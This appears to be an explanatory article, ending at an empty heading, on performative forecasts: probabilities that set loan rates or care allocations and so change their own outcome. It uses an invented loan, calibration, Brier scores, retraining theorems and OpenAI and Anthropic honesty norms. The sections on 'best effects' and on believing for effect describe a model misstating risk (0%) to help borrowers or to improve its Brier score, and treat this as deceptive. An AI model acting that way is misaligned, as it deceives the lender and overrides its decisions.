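# How an AI should state probabilities that set prices or allocations

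## When a stated probability sets a price

A bank estimates the chance that an applicant will fail to repay a loan and uses it to set the interest rate. An insurer sets premiums from the estimated chance of an accident, and a hospital may help patients in order of estimated need. Statistical models have supplied most of these estimates for decades, and language models have begun to contribute. The rate, the premium or the place in the queue then changes what people do, which changes the chance of the event being estimated. A forecast that influences its own outcome in this way is called a performative forecast. Unlike an ordinary forecaster, someone making a performative forecast has to work out which number is honest when the true probability depends on the number they announce.

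An estimate of default risk can affect whether the borrower defaults. A model makes the estimate from evidence about the applicant, such as income and past arrears, and a pricing rule turns it into an interest rate. The rate may change how carefully the borrower manages the debt (moral hazard, a change in behaviour caused by the terms of a loan or policy) and who accepts the offer (selection). A higher rate also raises the monthly payments, which can cause a default even if the borrower is just as careful. The lender then adds the repayment or default to the data from which it builds its next model.

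Announcing a 70% chance of rain changes who carries an umbrella but not whether it rains. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025), a review of research on predictions that affect their own outcomes, lists weather among the fields where such feedback loops are less common, and medical diagnosis and product recommendation among those where they are common. Climate forecasts do shape policies that affect later weather, as Perdomo (2025) notes in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, but over a day or a week a meteorologist can treat the chance of rain as independent of the forecast. A lender can't treat the chance of default that way, because it depends on the interest rate, which the lender sets using the forecast.

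### An invented loan

Some made-up numbers show what this does to a forecast. A lender pays 5% for its funds, lends for one year and recovers nothing from a borrower who defaults. It wants only to break even, so it adds no loading, the margin for cost, profit or caution that a real lender would put on top. If a share p of borrowers default, the remaining share 1 − p must bring back the whole cost of the money:

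(1 − p)(1 + r) = 1.05, so r = 1.05/(1 − p) − 1.

The borrower's true chance of default is 0.04 + 0.4r, where r is the interest rate, so raising the rate by ten percentage points raises the chance of default by four percentage points. The lender refuses any applicant whose stated risk of default is above 30%.

Putting the pricing rule into the default rule gives the true probability as a function of the stated one:

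f(p) = 0.04 + 0.4 × [1.05/(1 − p) − 1] = 0.42/(1 − p) − 0.36.

The response function f gives the true probability of the event after the forecaster announces p and the lender acts on it.

Suppose the lender has always lent to such people at a rate of 5%, and 6% of them have defaulted. It states a 6% risk of default, and the pricing rule turns that into a rate of 11.7%. At that rate, 8.7% of the borrowers default, so the forecast is too low even though the lender's records are accurate. The table gives the same calculation for other stated risks.

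| Stated risk | Rate | True risk at that rate | Lender's result per 100 lent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5.0% | 6.0% | −6.3 |
| 6% | 11.7% | 8.7% | −3.0 |
| 11.4% | 18.5% | 11.4% | 0 |
| 20% | 31.3% | 16.5% | +4.6 |
| 30% | 50.0% | 24.0% | +9.0 |

Only one row has the same figure in the first and third columns. A self-consistent forecast is a forecast that is still correct after people have heard it and acted on it, which in mathematical terms makes it a fixed point:

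p = f(p).

For the loan, this means p = 0.42/(1 − p) − 0.36, which rearranges to p² − 0.64p + 0.06 = 0. The roots are about 0.114 and 0.526. The lender would refuse the applicant at 52.6%, so the only self-consistent forecast in the lending range is about 11.4%, at a rate of about 18.5%.

A lender that understates risk loses money and will notice, but one that overstates it makes a profit, at least while applicants still accept the offer, so it sees no loss that would prompt it to look for the error. Above 30%, the lender makes no loan, so there is no repayment or default that could show a stated 35% was wrong.

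How much trouble a performative forecast causes depends on its sensitivity, which is how far the true probability moves when the stated one moves by a small amount. That is the slope of the response function:

f′(p) = 0.42/(1 − p)².

At the self-consistent forecast, where the stated risk equals the real risk that results, one extra point of stated risk raises the real risk by about 0.54 points. The effect grows as the stated risk rises, reaching 0.86 points at the 30% cut-off. A weather forecast has no such effect on the weather.

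In *Performative Prediction*, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) extend the vocabulary from one number to a model that scores many people. They measure sensitivity by how far the data distribution shifts when the model's parameters change. They also distinguish a performatively stable model, which best fits the data its own use produces, from a performatively optimal one, which has the best score after accounting for its effect on the data.

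### Calibration and the Brier score

Forecasters have long had ways of checking a stated probability, and most of them grew up around subjects like the weather. The basic check is calibration: of all the events to which a forecaster gives probability p, a share p should happen. With y = 1 if the event occurs and y = 0 if it does not, the condition is

Pr(y = 1 | stated probability = p) = p.

Calibration is a weak requirement. A lender that states its customers' average default rate as the probability for every customer is calibrated as long as that average holds, even though it hasn't distinguished safe customers from risky ones.

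A record of forecasts and outcomes also doesn't show whether the forecasts influenced the outcomes. If the lender states 11.4% for 10,000 applicants like the invented one, about 1,140 will default, and its record will look just like a good weather forecaster's, even though only about 600 would have defaulted at a 5% interest rate. Perdomo makes the same point more generally, that someone who sees only the forecasts and the outcomes could conclude that the forecaster is excellent and has no effect on the data.

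A proper scoring rule goes further and gives the forecaster a reason to be accurate case by case. It is a reward that is highest, on average, when forecasters report what they really believe. The best-known example is the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 and which penalises the squared gap between forecast and outcome:

Brier score = (p − y)².

A lower score is better, so the reward is the score with its sign reversed. If the true probability is q and the stated probability is p, the average penalty is q(1 − q) + (p − q)². The first term comes from chance, so the forecaster can reduce only the second, which is zero only when p = q. If the true risk is 10%, the average penalty is 0.09 for stating 10% and 0.10 for stating 20%, so a forecaster who believes the risk is 10% expects the lowest penalty from stating 10%.

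That argument holds q fixed while p varies, but for the loan q is f(p), so announcing a different p also changes q. A forecaster trying to improve its score can therefore either learn more about the borrower or move the borrower towards an outcome that is easier to predict. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call these learning and steering. Ordinary machine learning studied only learning, because its standard formulation assumes that no model can affect the process that generates its data.

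### Self-fulfilling and self-defeating forecasts

In the loan example, stating a higher risk raises the true risk. Such forecasts are usually called self-fulfilling, and lending is the standard example. Fybish and Susnjak describe a bank that charges an applicant a high rate because its model marks them as high-risk, and the burden of that rate causes the default the model predicted. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), another survey, describes the same loop but reaches a conclusion that sounds like the opposite, that the model underestimates the risk because the higher rate makes default more likely.

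Both can happen, as the table shows. When the starting forecast is below 11.4%, the true risk exceeds it and the model underestimates, while above 11.4% the true risk rises but stays below the forecast. For example, a stated 20% produces a default risk of 16.5%, which is five points higher than the self-consistent forecast would have produced but 3.5 points below the stated figure. "Self-fulfilling" is too strong a term here, since only about half of any error comes true.

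*Dissecting Performative Prediction* suggests solving the rate problem by predicting default conditional on the interest rate. For the invented loan, that would mean reporting the rule 0.04 + 0.4r and leaving the choice of r to the lender. According to the survey, a different reaction is harder to fix. Applicants who know a model exists may change their payment patterns to suit it, and the patterns in the old data then no longer mean what they did.

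The loop can repeat for companies because they refinance. Bet, Dainelli and Fabrizi (2023), in *The financial health of a company and the risk of its default*, model a firm whose lenders reset its rate whenever their estimate of its default risk changes. The new rate changes the firm's interest bill, which changes its default risk, so the lenders revise the rate again. A fixed-rate contract shields the borrower from this effect while it lasts. Bet and colleagues argue that banks' credit-scoring systems ignore the effect almost entirely. In their account, either the rate reaches a level at which the risk estimate stops changing, or the rate and the estimate push each other up until no rate compensates the lenders for the risk and the firm loses access to credit.

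Changing one number in the invented loan would create that vicious circle. If the chance of default were 0.04 + 0.6r, the response function would be 0.63/(1 − p) − 0.56. This is above p everywhere in the lending range, so every stated probability at which the lender is willing to lend would be too low. A stated 5% would produce 10.3%, a stated 20% would produce 22.8%, and a stated 30% would produce 34%. The applicant's chance of default would be only 7% at a 5% interest rate, but no rate would cover the risk it creates.

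Other forecasts make themselves less likely to come true. Fybish and Susnjak give the example of hospital models that estimate whether a patient will be readmitted soon after discharge. A high score triggers follow-up care, which keeps the patient well and prevents the readmission, so the response function slopes downwards. A hospital that judged its model by accuracy alone would count each prevented readmission as a mistake. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner point out that traffic predictions behave similarly, because drivers who hear that a road is clear fill it up.

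Whether a forecast makes the predicted outcome more or less likely depends on how an institution uses it. Fybish and Susnjak pair the readmission model with one that estimates whether a patient will die. If a high estimate leads doctors to withdraw life-saving treatment, the forecast helps to cause the death. Similarly, a lender could respond to a high default score with a smaller loan or a longer term instead of a higher rate, and the same score might then prevent defaults. Working out a response function therefore requires knowing both the model and the policy that acts on its output.

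### From Morgenstern's doubt to the proofs of 1954

Economists and sociologists debated how forecasts affect outcomes long before machine learning. In 1928 the economist Oskar Morgenstern, later a founder of game theory, concluded that economic theory and statistics could not deliver economic forecasts. As Hardt and Mendler-Dünner retell his argument, any forecast with enough authority and reach would set off economic activity that altered the outcome. In 1948 the sociologist Robert Merton named the opposite danger the self-fulfilling prophecy, a false belief that leads people to act in ways that make it true, as when a rumour of insolvency starts a run that ruins a sound bank. Two papers answered Morgenstern in 1954, one by Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani on prices and one by Herbert Simon on elections, where a published poll may draw voters to the leader or to the underdog. Grunberg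 and Modigliani distinguished private predictions, which nobody hears and which change nothing, from public ones. They proved that a correct public prediction exists whenever the outcome depends continuously on the forecast. Simon's version of the proof uses a square with the forecast along the bottom and the outcome up the side. Any unbroken line that crosses from the left edge to the right within the square must touch the diagonal where forecast and outcome are equal.

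The proof refutes Morgenstern's claim of impossibility, but it does not show that the correct forecast will be a welcome one. In the steeper version of the loan, if the lender keeps lending however high the interest rate and the default probability is capped at 100%, the self-consistent forecast that the theorem guarantees is certain default.

Continuity is also a real restriction, because institutions often use thresholds. Suppose a hospital sends a nurse to every patient with a stated readmission risk of 20% or more, and one patient's risk is 25% without a nurse and 10% with one. Any stated risk of 20% or more makes the true risk 10%, and any lower number leaves it at 25%, so no stated number is correct. If the hospital instead scaled its help smoothly with the stated risk p, so that the true risk was 0.25 − 0.5p, then 16.7% would be correct.

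The 1954 proofs also gave no practical way to find the right number, and Perdomo tried to provide one. The method learns from the outcomes of its own forecasts, and it doesn't need continuity because the forecaster can randomise. In the weakest version, forecasts and outcomes need to agree only on average. The hospital could meet this standard by stating slightly under 20% for two in three such patients and slightly over 20% for the third. About 20% of all these patients would then return, matching the average forecast, but the true figure would be 25% in the group with the lower forecast and 10% in the other. Perdomo acknowledges that passing even much stricter tests does not make a forecast desirable.

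### Where language models stood in 2026

In most of the uses that firms and regulators documented in 2026, a language model did not set the price directly. Since May, for example, drivers in seven American states have been able to get a quote from Liberty Mutual, the country's seventh-largest car insurer, without leaving ChatGPT. The model collects their answers to a short series of questions, and the company's own rating engine calculates the price, according to Liberty Mutual's *App in ChatGPT allows users to get an accurate auto insurance quote* (2026). The model can still affect the premium if it records an answer wrongly, but it does not state a probability of an accident.

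European insurers have been similarly careful. EIOPA (2026), the European Union's insurance supervisor, surveyed 347 insurers in 25 countries and found that nearly two-thirds were using generative AI, most of them still testing concepts. Of the uses they reported, 64% were internal tools, which extract data from medical reports or invoices, draft text, or assist underwriters. EIOPA describes strong human oversight, and its summary of the survey does not list setting premiums among the uses. An underwriting assistant may influence a premium through the person who reads its output, so it is fair to say that it advises on premiums.

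In lending, a language model can shape a risk estimate without producing it. In *Long Text to Predictive Features*, Dai, Ma and colleagues (2026), including a researcher at the Chinese company Qfin Holdings, had a language model write small programs that extract numerical features from long texts such as credit reports and records of customer calls. A conventional tree-based model then calculates the risk from those features, so any probability that reaches a pricing rule comes from the tree model. The language model isn't called for each new case, partly because that would be slow and expensive. In five live risk-control applications, the features outperformed hand-written ones in all 15 monthly comparisons, by 0.02 to 1.56 percentage points on a standard measure of how well a score separates good cases from bad, though the smallest gains are negligible.

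Erste Bank in Austria tried a prototype checker that Voboril (2026) built on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and describes in *LLM-Based Policy Compliance Verification of Loan Applications*. It compares corporate loan applications with the bank's lending rules. On 11 real applications, it caught 11 of 13 known policy exceptions and some that the bank's staff had missed, but it also raised false alarms. The rules include a maximum permitted probability of default for each group of customers. The checker reads that probability rather than estimating it, and reviewers still make the decision.

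Bloomberg's *An AI Agent Takes Over a Store and Orders Too Many Candles* (2026) describes Andon Market, a San Francisco shop where a language model agent called Luna chooses the stock and sets the prices. But the price of a board game there doesn't depend on a stated probability about the customer, and it doesn't make the customer more likely to default.

The closest example of the full chain is an allocation by WeChat Pay, the Chinese payment service. Every day it runs a small language model over about 50 million active merchants to pick out a fixed number of suspects, and a larger model then ranks them for risk-control action by its own score. *SeqLLM* (2026) reports that 97.5% of the merchants this system flagged proved to be risky within 30 days, against 92.0% for the language model that WeChat Pay had used before. The comparison drew on a three-month shadow evaluation, a trial in which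 a system produces scores but nobody acts on them. In Grunberg and Modigliani's terms, those were private predictions. Once the service acts on the ranking, the forecast is in effect public, and its accuracy is harder to measure because a merchant that WeChat Pay stops in time may never do the harm that would have confirmed the score.

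## What honesty can mean for a number that changes its own outcome

A weather forecaster is honest if it says what it believes. In the loan example, the lender wants one number, but the forecaster has a different estimate for each interest rate. It believes that 6% of such applicants default at a 5% rate and 11.4% at an 18.5% rate, with other estimates for the rates in between.

Suppose the lender charges these applicants 8% today and asks an AI model for their probability of default before setting a new rate. The model has the default rule, 0.04 + 0.4r, and the lender's break-even pricing rule. The table compares four rules the model might follow when it answers.

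| Rule | What the lender hears | Rate that follows | Default at that rate | Lender's result per 100 lent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Today's price | 7.2% | 13.1% | 9.3% | −2.3 |
| Self-consistent | 11.4% | 18.5% | 11.4% | 0 |
| Schedule | 7.2% at 8%, 10% at 15%, 12% at 20% | 18.5%, if it wants to break even | 11.4% | 0 |
| Best effects | 0% | 5.0% | 6.0% | −6.3 |

### The probability at today's price

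The figure of 7.2% matches the lender's records and isn't false, but it leaves out the condition "at an 8% rate". Without it, a lender will take 7.2% as the risk on the loan it is about to make. Models trained on past loans give similar figures because their data come from borrowers who paid the old rates.

The same kind of number can be what the listener needs if its condition is stated. A hospital deciding who should get a nurse's visit needs to know each patient's risk of readmission without the visit. If a patient's risk is 25% without a nurse and 10% with one, 25% is the useful answer, even though the hospital hopes to lower that risk. That answer is close to a forecast of what would happen if nobody read it. The lender uses its number differently, to cover the losses that will follow from the new rate.

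### The number that stays true

The self-consistent forecast gives the lender what it needs for that purpose. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) adopts it as the standard of honesty, calling a prediction honest if it matches what the expert believes after making it. The paper uses this standard because a listener can safely act on a stated probability that is close to the one that results, but can't conclude anything from it if the gap could be any size.

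That is a good reason to prefer 11.4% to 7.2% when the lender insists on a single number. But the standard concerns beliefs, so an honest forecast can still be wrong. Suppose the model has the right figure for an 8% rate but underestimates by half how strongly borrowers react to higher rates. It would then state 8.6% and expect that figure to hold, but 9.9% of borrowers would default. Oesterheld and colleagues assume that the expert knows the response function, which is a demanding assumption for a lender's model.

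The probability also depends on what the lender pays for its funds. For a lender that pays 3% instead of 5%, the self-consistent forecast for the same applicant is about 9.6%, at a loan rate of 13.9%. Two honest forecasts for one applicant could therefore differ, and neither would be safe to pass on without the loan rate. The lender knows the rate and is not misled, but a landlord or credit bureau that heard only "11.4%" would probably take it as a fact about the applicant's reliability, when the same person would have a 6% chance of default at a 5% rate.

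Sometimes no forecast would stay accurate once people acted on it, as with the hospital that sends a nurse whenever the stated risk reaches 20%, and sometimes several would. Oesterheld and colleagues imagine a newspaper whose AI predicts whether a bank will suffer a run, and whose readers decide whether to withdraw their money partly based on the prediction. With the response function they chose, forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% would all come true. All three would count as honest, but the bank's customers would much prefer the first. The researchers acknowledge this limit. They would prefer an oracle (a system that only answers questions) that does not think about how to influence the world at all. Failing that, it should pick good self-consistent forecasts over bad ones, or people should consult it only where there is a single self-consistent forecast and they would welcome it.

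### A schedule of probabilities

A conditional forecast gives a probability for each price and leaves the choice of price to the lender. Here the model would report probabilities of 7.2% at a rate of 8%, 10% at 15% and 12% at 20%, or the rule 0.04 + 0.4r, where r is the rate. A range such as "7% to 12%" would omit which probability goes with which rate.

The schedule can be correct even where no single number can. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) illustrates this with a simplified epidemic. Policymakers impose social distancing if forecasters put the chance of a large outbreak above one half, and distancing always prevents the outbreak. A forecast above one half therefore prevents the outbreak it predicts, and any other forecast lets the outbreak happen. But the pair "an outbreak without distancing,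 none with it" is correct whatever the policymakers do.

This works only if the forecast affects the outcome solely through the action it is conditional on. The invented loan meets this requirement because the stated risk affects the borrower only through the rate. But a real applicant might see the schedule and become discouraged, or another bank might see it and cut the applicant's overdraft. The figures would then have to be conditional on those reactions too.

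A schedule also contains claims that nobody will check. Boeken and colleagues distinguish between being correct for actions that may follow the forecast and being correct for those that never will. If the lender always charges 18.5%, its records can be used to check the schedule only at that rate. A model could estimate a 15% risk of default at an 8% interest rate when the true risk is 7.2%, and the lender's records would never show the error.

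If the model fills in every row sincerely, this rule misleads no one. The lender can solve (0.96 − 0.4r)(1 + r) = 1.05 and get 18.5%, the same rate that the self-consistent forecast produces, but now it can see how much of the risk comes from its own price. It could also use the same honest estimates to find the most profitable rate, which is much harsher for borrowers. Within its 30% limit on risk, that rate is 65%, at which 30% of borrowers default and the lender still makes 10.5 per 100 lent, as long as applicants keep accepting.

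### The number with the best effects

A model designed only to benefit borrowers would state 0%. The lender would then charge 5%, and 6% of borrowers would default, the lowest rate any forecast could produce. Among 10,000 people who each borrow 100, there would be about 540 fewer defaults than under the self-consistent forecast. This would cost the lender 63,000, or roughly 116 per default prevented, which is more than the loan itself.

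A government or charity might still think that worth paying for, but the lender believes it is breaking even and never agreed to the subsidy the model has made it pay. The model could have sought the same result openly by giving the schedule and arguing for a rate of 5%.

Choosing the number with the "best effects" also requires deciding whom the effects should be best for. Under the same pricing rule, a model designed to maximize the lender's profit would state 30%, which brings in 9.0 per 100. A model designed to help a particular patient could exaggerate that patient's need for treatment, which would make the next patient in the queue wait longer. Once people learn that a forecaster picks numbers this way, they have to guess whose interests each number serves, and a sensible lender would stop using the numbers to set rates. Choosing numbers for their effects works only on people who don't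 know about it, which suggests that the practice is deceptive.

### Believing something for the sake of its effect

A model that expects 6% and states 0% is lying. It would not be lying if it believed the useful number, 0%, which raises the question of whether a forecaster may adopt a belief because of its effects. Philosophers have studied this question in epistemic decision theory, which treats choosing a degree of belief like choosing an action, with accuracy as the goal.

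Hilary Greaves's *Epistemic Decision Theory* (2013) tests the approach on beliefs that affect their own accuracy. In one case, Alice hopes for promotion from an insecure boss who likes diffident staff, so if her confidence of success is x, her chance of success is 1 − x. The natural answer is a confidence of one half, where her confidence equals her chance of success. In a much less comfortable case, Emily sees a child playing in front of her, while ten more children in a summerhouse can read her mind. If x is her confidence that there is a child in front of her, each of the ten will come out with probability 1 − x/2.

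If Emily believes her eyes, each of the ten other children has a 50% chance of coming out, and her expected Brier penalties total at least 2.5. If she convinces herself that there is no child in front of her, all ten come out. She predicts this with certainty, so her total penalty is 1, all of it from the false belief. Under a theory on which she should be as accurate as possible overall, she should therefore disbelieve what she can plainly see. Greaves found no version of the theory that agreed with intuition in such cases.

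Jason Konek and Benjamin Levinstein (2019) replied in *The Foundations of Epistemic Decision Theory* that an act is good if it improves the world, while a belief is good if it fits the world. Making oneself disbelieve in the child may be an effective act, but it produces a belief that doesn't fit the world and so isn't rational. In the loan case, the wish to prevent defaults is a reason to charge 5%, or to urge the lender to, but it is no reason to believe 0%.

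The reply seems right about Emily, but it helps less when any of several beliefs would be accurate once held. Greaves also describes such a case. Bob is about to leap across a chasm, and his chance of success equals his confidence. If he talks himself into certainty, he will be both safe and correct, and it is hard to see what he has done wrong. The objection therefore applies to adopting false beliefs for their effects, and doesn't settle how to choose among beliefs that would each come true.

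Emily's trade was worthwhile only with ten other children, but a lender's model can gain by misstating a single applicant's risk if its developer rewards it with the Brier score. Stating 0% brings an average penalty of 0.060, against 0.101 for the self-consistent 11.4%, because a borrower who pays less interest is more predictable. The borrower would also prefer 0%, so a lender that noticed this forecast could not tell whether the model stated it out of kindness or to get a better score. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that every strictly proper scoring rule, including the Brier score, has cases like this, even when only one forecast is self-consistent.

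### Estimate, loading and decision

People sometimes defend a distorted number as prudent. Whether that defence works depends on separating the estimate of what will happen at a given price, the loading added to that estimate, and the decision about whether to lend and at what rate. A single "risk score" can combine all three.

Actuaries have long separated the first two. Under Solvency II, the European Union's rules for insurers, the value of an insurer's obligations is normally the sum of a best estimate, which is the probability-weighted average of future cash flows, and a risk margin. The EU's capital rules for banks similarly require a margin of conservatism on a bank's own estimates of default. A reader who sees the estimate and the margin separately can tell how much of the total is caution.

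Uncertainty alone does not justify a higher estimate. Suppose a model assigns equal probability to borrowers reacting to the interest rate with a strength of 0.3 or 0.5, instead of using a known value of 0.4. At a rate of 18.5%, the chance of default is 9.6% in the first case and 13.3% in the second, so the probability for the next borrower is the average, 11.4%. A careful lender may want to be able to survive a default rate of 13.3%, but the extra 1.9 points are a safety margin and don't change the estimate.

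Now suppose the model states 20% to be on the safe side. The lender charges 31.3%, and 16.5% of borrowers default. An honest account of that rate would separate the 25.7% the lender needs to break even at that level of default from the remaining 5.5 points, which are loading. The lender thinks there is no loading and may well add some. The applicant, told that the rate reflects a 20% risk, can't see that part of it is a margin.

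A forecaster who presents a cautious number as an estimate is being dishonest if they know the listener will take it for the probability. If the lender asked for a prudent figure, or the model labels it as one, giving the same 20% deceives nobody. Lenders who expect padding could correct for it if it were a known amount, the same for every applicant, but then the forecaster could easily state it separately.

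The parts still affect each other when they are kept separate. If the lender openly adds a loading of two percentage points to its break-even rate, the higher rate causes more defaults, which raise the break-even rate further. The self-consistent forecast rises from 11.4% to 13.2%, and the borrower's rate rises by 4.4 points, from 18.5% to 22.9%. A model therefore needs the loading to give a single probability, but not to give the schedule, which stays the same whatever the lender adds.

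### What OpenAI and Anthropic ask of their models

OpenAI and Anthropic have both published general honesty norms for their models. These norms fairly clearly rule out stating whichever number would have the best effects, but they leave more room for the other three rules.

The Model Spec is OpenAI's public description of how it wants its models to behave, which it reorganised around five values in October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need good judgement in situations their instructions don't explicitly address, and a request for a probability that will change the outcome looks like one of them. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), honesty and transparency include being truthful about what the model knows and what it is uncertain about. Minimising harm includes taking account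 of the foreseeable consequences of the model's actions.

For a lender's model those two values can conflict, since a lower number would spare some borrowers from default. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, quotes OpenAI's warning that a model takes agency away from people when it replaces their judgement with its own, whether about one person's real wishes or about society's future. By that reasoning, a model should not state 0% to get borrowers cheap credit, because it would be replacing the lender's judgement with its own. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), published earlier, in March, similarly treats benefiting humanity as the company's goal and not one for its models to pursue on their own. Nor should a model state a low risk because a loan officer hopes to close a sale. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core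 values*, reports that the models should not tell people what they think people want to hear, and that OpenAI admits they do not yet fully live up to the Model Spec.

7.2%, 11.4% and the schedule are all true if worded correctly, so truthfulness does not settle which of them to give. The guidance on side effects might favour the schedule, if extra defaults count as a side effect of stating a number. But Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI has moved the instruction to control and communicate side effects from the root level to the user level. Nobody outside the company can override root-level instructions, but an explicit request can override user-level ones, so a lender could tell the model to leave the warning out.

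The required format may leave the model no choice about how to state the probability. In an earlier edition of the Model Spec, OpenAI (2025) observed that some developers pass a model's output straight to an application, which typically requires a precise format, and that the model can't know whether there is a separate end user. A field that accepts one number between 0 and 1 has no room for a schedule or for the words "at an 8% rate". The applicant who will pay the rate isn't part of the conversation, and so has no place in the chain of command that determines whose instructions count.

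The January 2026 version of Anthropic's constitution for its model Claude is more specific about confidence and misleading truths. Claude should be calibrated and convey neither more nor less confidence than it has. Anthropic rules out white lies, which would cover a well-meant 0%, and false impressions created by technically true statements. The second prohibition would count against giving the bare 7.2% if the model knows how the lender will read it. These norms apply to sincere assertions, not to role-play or other cases where the model clearly isn't giving its own view, so a figure that both sides understand to be padded would presumably be acceptable. Claude should also influence people only by legitimate means such as evidence and sound argument.

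Calibration can't decide between the remaining answers, because 7.2% is calibrated for loans at 8% and 11.4% for loans at 18.5%. The constitution's test for influence doesn't help much either. An accurate 11.4% is honest evidence, but it also leads the lender to set a rate that nearly doubles the borrower's chance of default compared with a loan at 5%. Still, if an application has space for only one number and a short comment, a model guided by either company's norms could usefully enter 11.4% and write in the comment that the figure assumes a rate of 18.5%.

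## Theory: when repeated forecasting settles down, and what stability is worth

A model can output 11.4% at once only if it is built with knowledge of how borrowers react to interest rates. Most lenders lack that knowledge, but they have records of past loans and refit their models as newer records come in. For the invented loan, repeated refitting is enough to find the self-consistent forecast.

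Suppose the lender's first forecast is 7.2%, the default rate on its old loans at 8% interest. Each year it charges the break-even interest rate for the forecast risk, waits for the loans to end, and uses the observed default rate as its next forecast.

| Year | Stated risk | Rate | Defaults | Lender's result per 100 lent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.2% | 13.1% | 9.3% | −2.3 |
| 2 | 9.3% | 15.7% | 10.3% | −1.2 |
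| 3 | 10.3% | 17.0% | 10.8% | −0.6 |
| 4 | 10.8% | 17.7% | 11.1% | −0.3 |

The forecasts approach 11.4%. The sensitivity there is about 0.54, so an error of one point in this year's forecast leaves an error of about half a point in next year's. A lender that starts at 30% then forecasts 24.0%, 19.3%, 16.0% and 14.0%. It also approaches 11.4%, but more slowly at first because the sensitivity is greater at high stated risks.

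### Stable and optimal models

The general theory comes from Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020). Their paper *Performative Prediction* describes a model's influence with a distribution map, written D(θ). θ is the model's parameters, such as the weights a credit score puts on income and past arrears, and D(θ) is the population of applicants and outcomes that results when the lender uses that model. For the invented loan, the model is a single number p, and D(p) is a population in which a share f(p) defaults.

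A loss function measures how badly a model does on one case, as the Brier score does. Write L(θ′, θ) for the average loss of model θ′ on the data that model θ produces. A model's performative risk is L(θ, θ), its average loss on its own data. The definitions of a stable and an optimal model then differ in one symbol:

Stable: L(θ, θ) ≤ L(θ′, θ) for every other model θ′.

Optimal: L(θ, θ) ≤ L(θ′, θ′) for every other model θ′.

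The test for an optimal model is harder, because it compares the model with what each rival would achieve on the rival's own data.

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues illustrate the difference with a coin whose bias depends on the forecast. Suppose a forecaster announces a probability of heads of 0.5 + θ, and the true probability is then 0.6 + 0.2θ. Announcing 62.5% makes the true probability 62.5%, so that forecast is stable, with an average Brier score of 0.2344. Announcing 66.7% raises the true probability only to 63.3%, yet it scores 0.2333, which is slightly better and the best score possible. The exaggeration makes the coin easier to predict by pushing it further from even odds. For the same kind of reason, the optimal forecast for the loan under the Brier score is 0%. A forecast can therefore be optimal in this theory without being accurate or honest.

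### The retraining theorem

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues proved that repeated retraining converges to a single stable model if the loss is well behaved and the model's influence is weak enough. The loss has to be strongly convex in the parameters, which means that it curves upwards everywhere by at least some amount γ. Any data set then has one best model, and the loss rises more and more steeply as the parameters move away from it. The loss also has to be smooth, so that when the data move a small distance, the slope of the loss changes by at most β times that distance. Finally, the sensitivity ε, which is the furthest the data can move when the parameters move by one unit, has to be below the ratio of those two constants:

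ε < γ/β.

The paper uses the earth mover's distance to measure how much the data distribution shifts. This distance is the least work needed to turn one distribution into another, where work is the amount of probability moved multiplied by how far it moves.

The proof follows a change around the loop. If the parameters move by a distance d, the data move by at most εd. Smoothness means that this changes the slope of the loss by at most βεd. Since the loss curves by at least γ, the new best model is at most βεd/γ away from the old one. Each retraining therefore moves the model at most εβ/γ times as far as the previous one did, and after k rounds

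distance from the stable model ≤ (εβ/γ)^k × starting distance.

For the Brier score both constants are 2, so the condition is that the slope of the response function stays below 1. In the invented loan example the slope is at most 0.86 anywhere in the lending range, so the theorem applies. With a slope of 0.86, it guarantees that three retrainings will cut the error to at most 63% of its starting size. In the table they cut it to 14%, because the slope between 7.2% and 11.4% is close to one half.

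### How retraining fails

If any one of these conditions fails, retraining may never settle. In the steeper version of the loan, where the chance of default is 0.04 + 0.6r, a lender that starts at 7% states 11.7%, 15.4%, 18.5%, 21.3%, 24.0% and 26.9% in the following years. The next figure is 30.2%, at which point the lender stops lending. The sensitivity is 0.73 at the start and doesn't pass 1 until the stated risk reaches about 20.6%. The condition has to hold over the whole range, so a lender that measured the sensitivity only in the first year would wrongly expect its forecasts to settle.

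A cut-off violates the condition because a tiny change in the forecast can cause a large change in the outcome. Suppose the hospital that sends a nurse to patients with a stated readmission risk of 20% or more refits its model each month to the previous month's patients. One month it states 25%, sends nurses, and sees 10% of patients return. The next month it states 10%, sends no nurses, and sees 25% return. The forecast keeps alternating indefinitely, so whether a patient gets a nurse depends on the month of discharge.

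The need for strong convexity is less obvious, because ordinary machine learning often works without it. The 2020 paper gives an example with a loss of βyθ, where θ lies between −1 and 1 and the outcome y equals εθ. The loss is linear in θ, so the best model is −1 if y is positive, however small, and 1 if y is negative. Unless it starts at exactly 0, retraining jumps between these two extremes forever, even if the model has almost no influence on the data.

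Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues also simulated retraining on credit data. They took 18,357 borrowers from a public data set, with ten features for each. About 45% of the borrowers had defaulted. The simulated borrowers could adjust three features (credit line use, number of open credit lines and number of real-estate loans) to lower their predicted risk. Each borrower shifted a feature by ε times the weight the logistic regression model gave it, and the researchers then refitted the model. Retraining converged in a few rounds when ε was small and failed to converge when it was large. In a smaller version with two features, the model oscillated at a large ε.

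The theorem's condition held only at ε = 0.01. The loss's guaranteed curvature, γ, came from a small penalty and was about 0.054, while β was at least 2, so the limit on ε, γ/β, was at most 0.027. A gentler method, which takes one small step towards a better model in each round, also converged for small values of ε, although none of the values tried met that method's condition. The theorems' conditions therefore seem stricter than necessary, at least for this data set. But the simulated borrowers adjusted their features only to game the score, and this never changed whether they defaulted. The simulation therefore doesn't test the loop in the invented loan, where the interest rate itself causes defaults.

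### When the influence is strong

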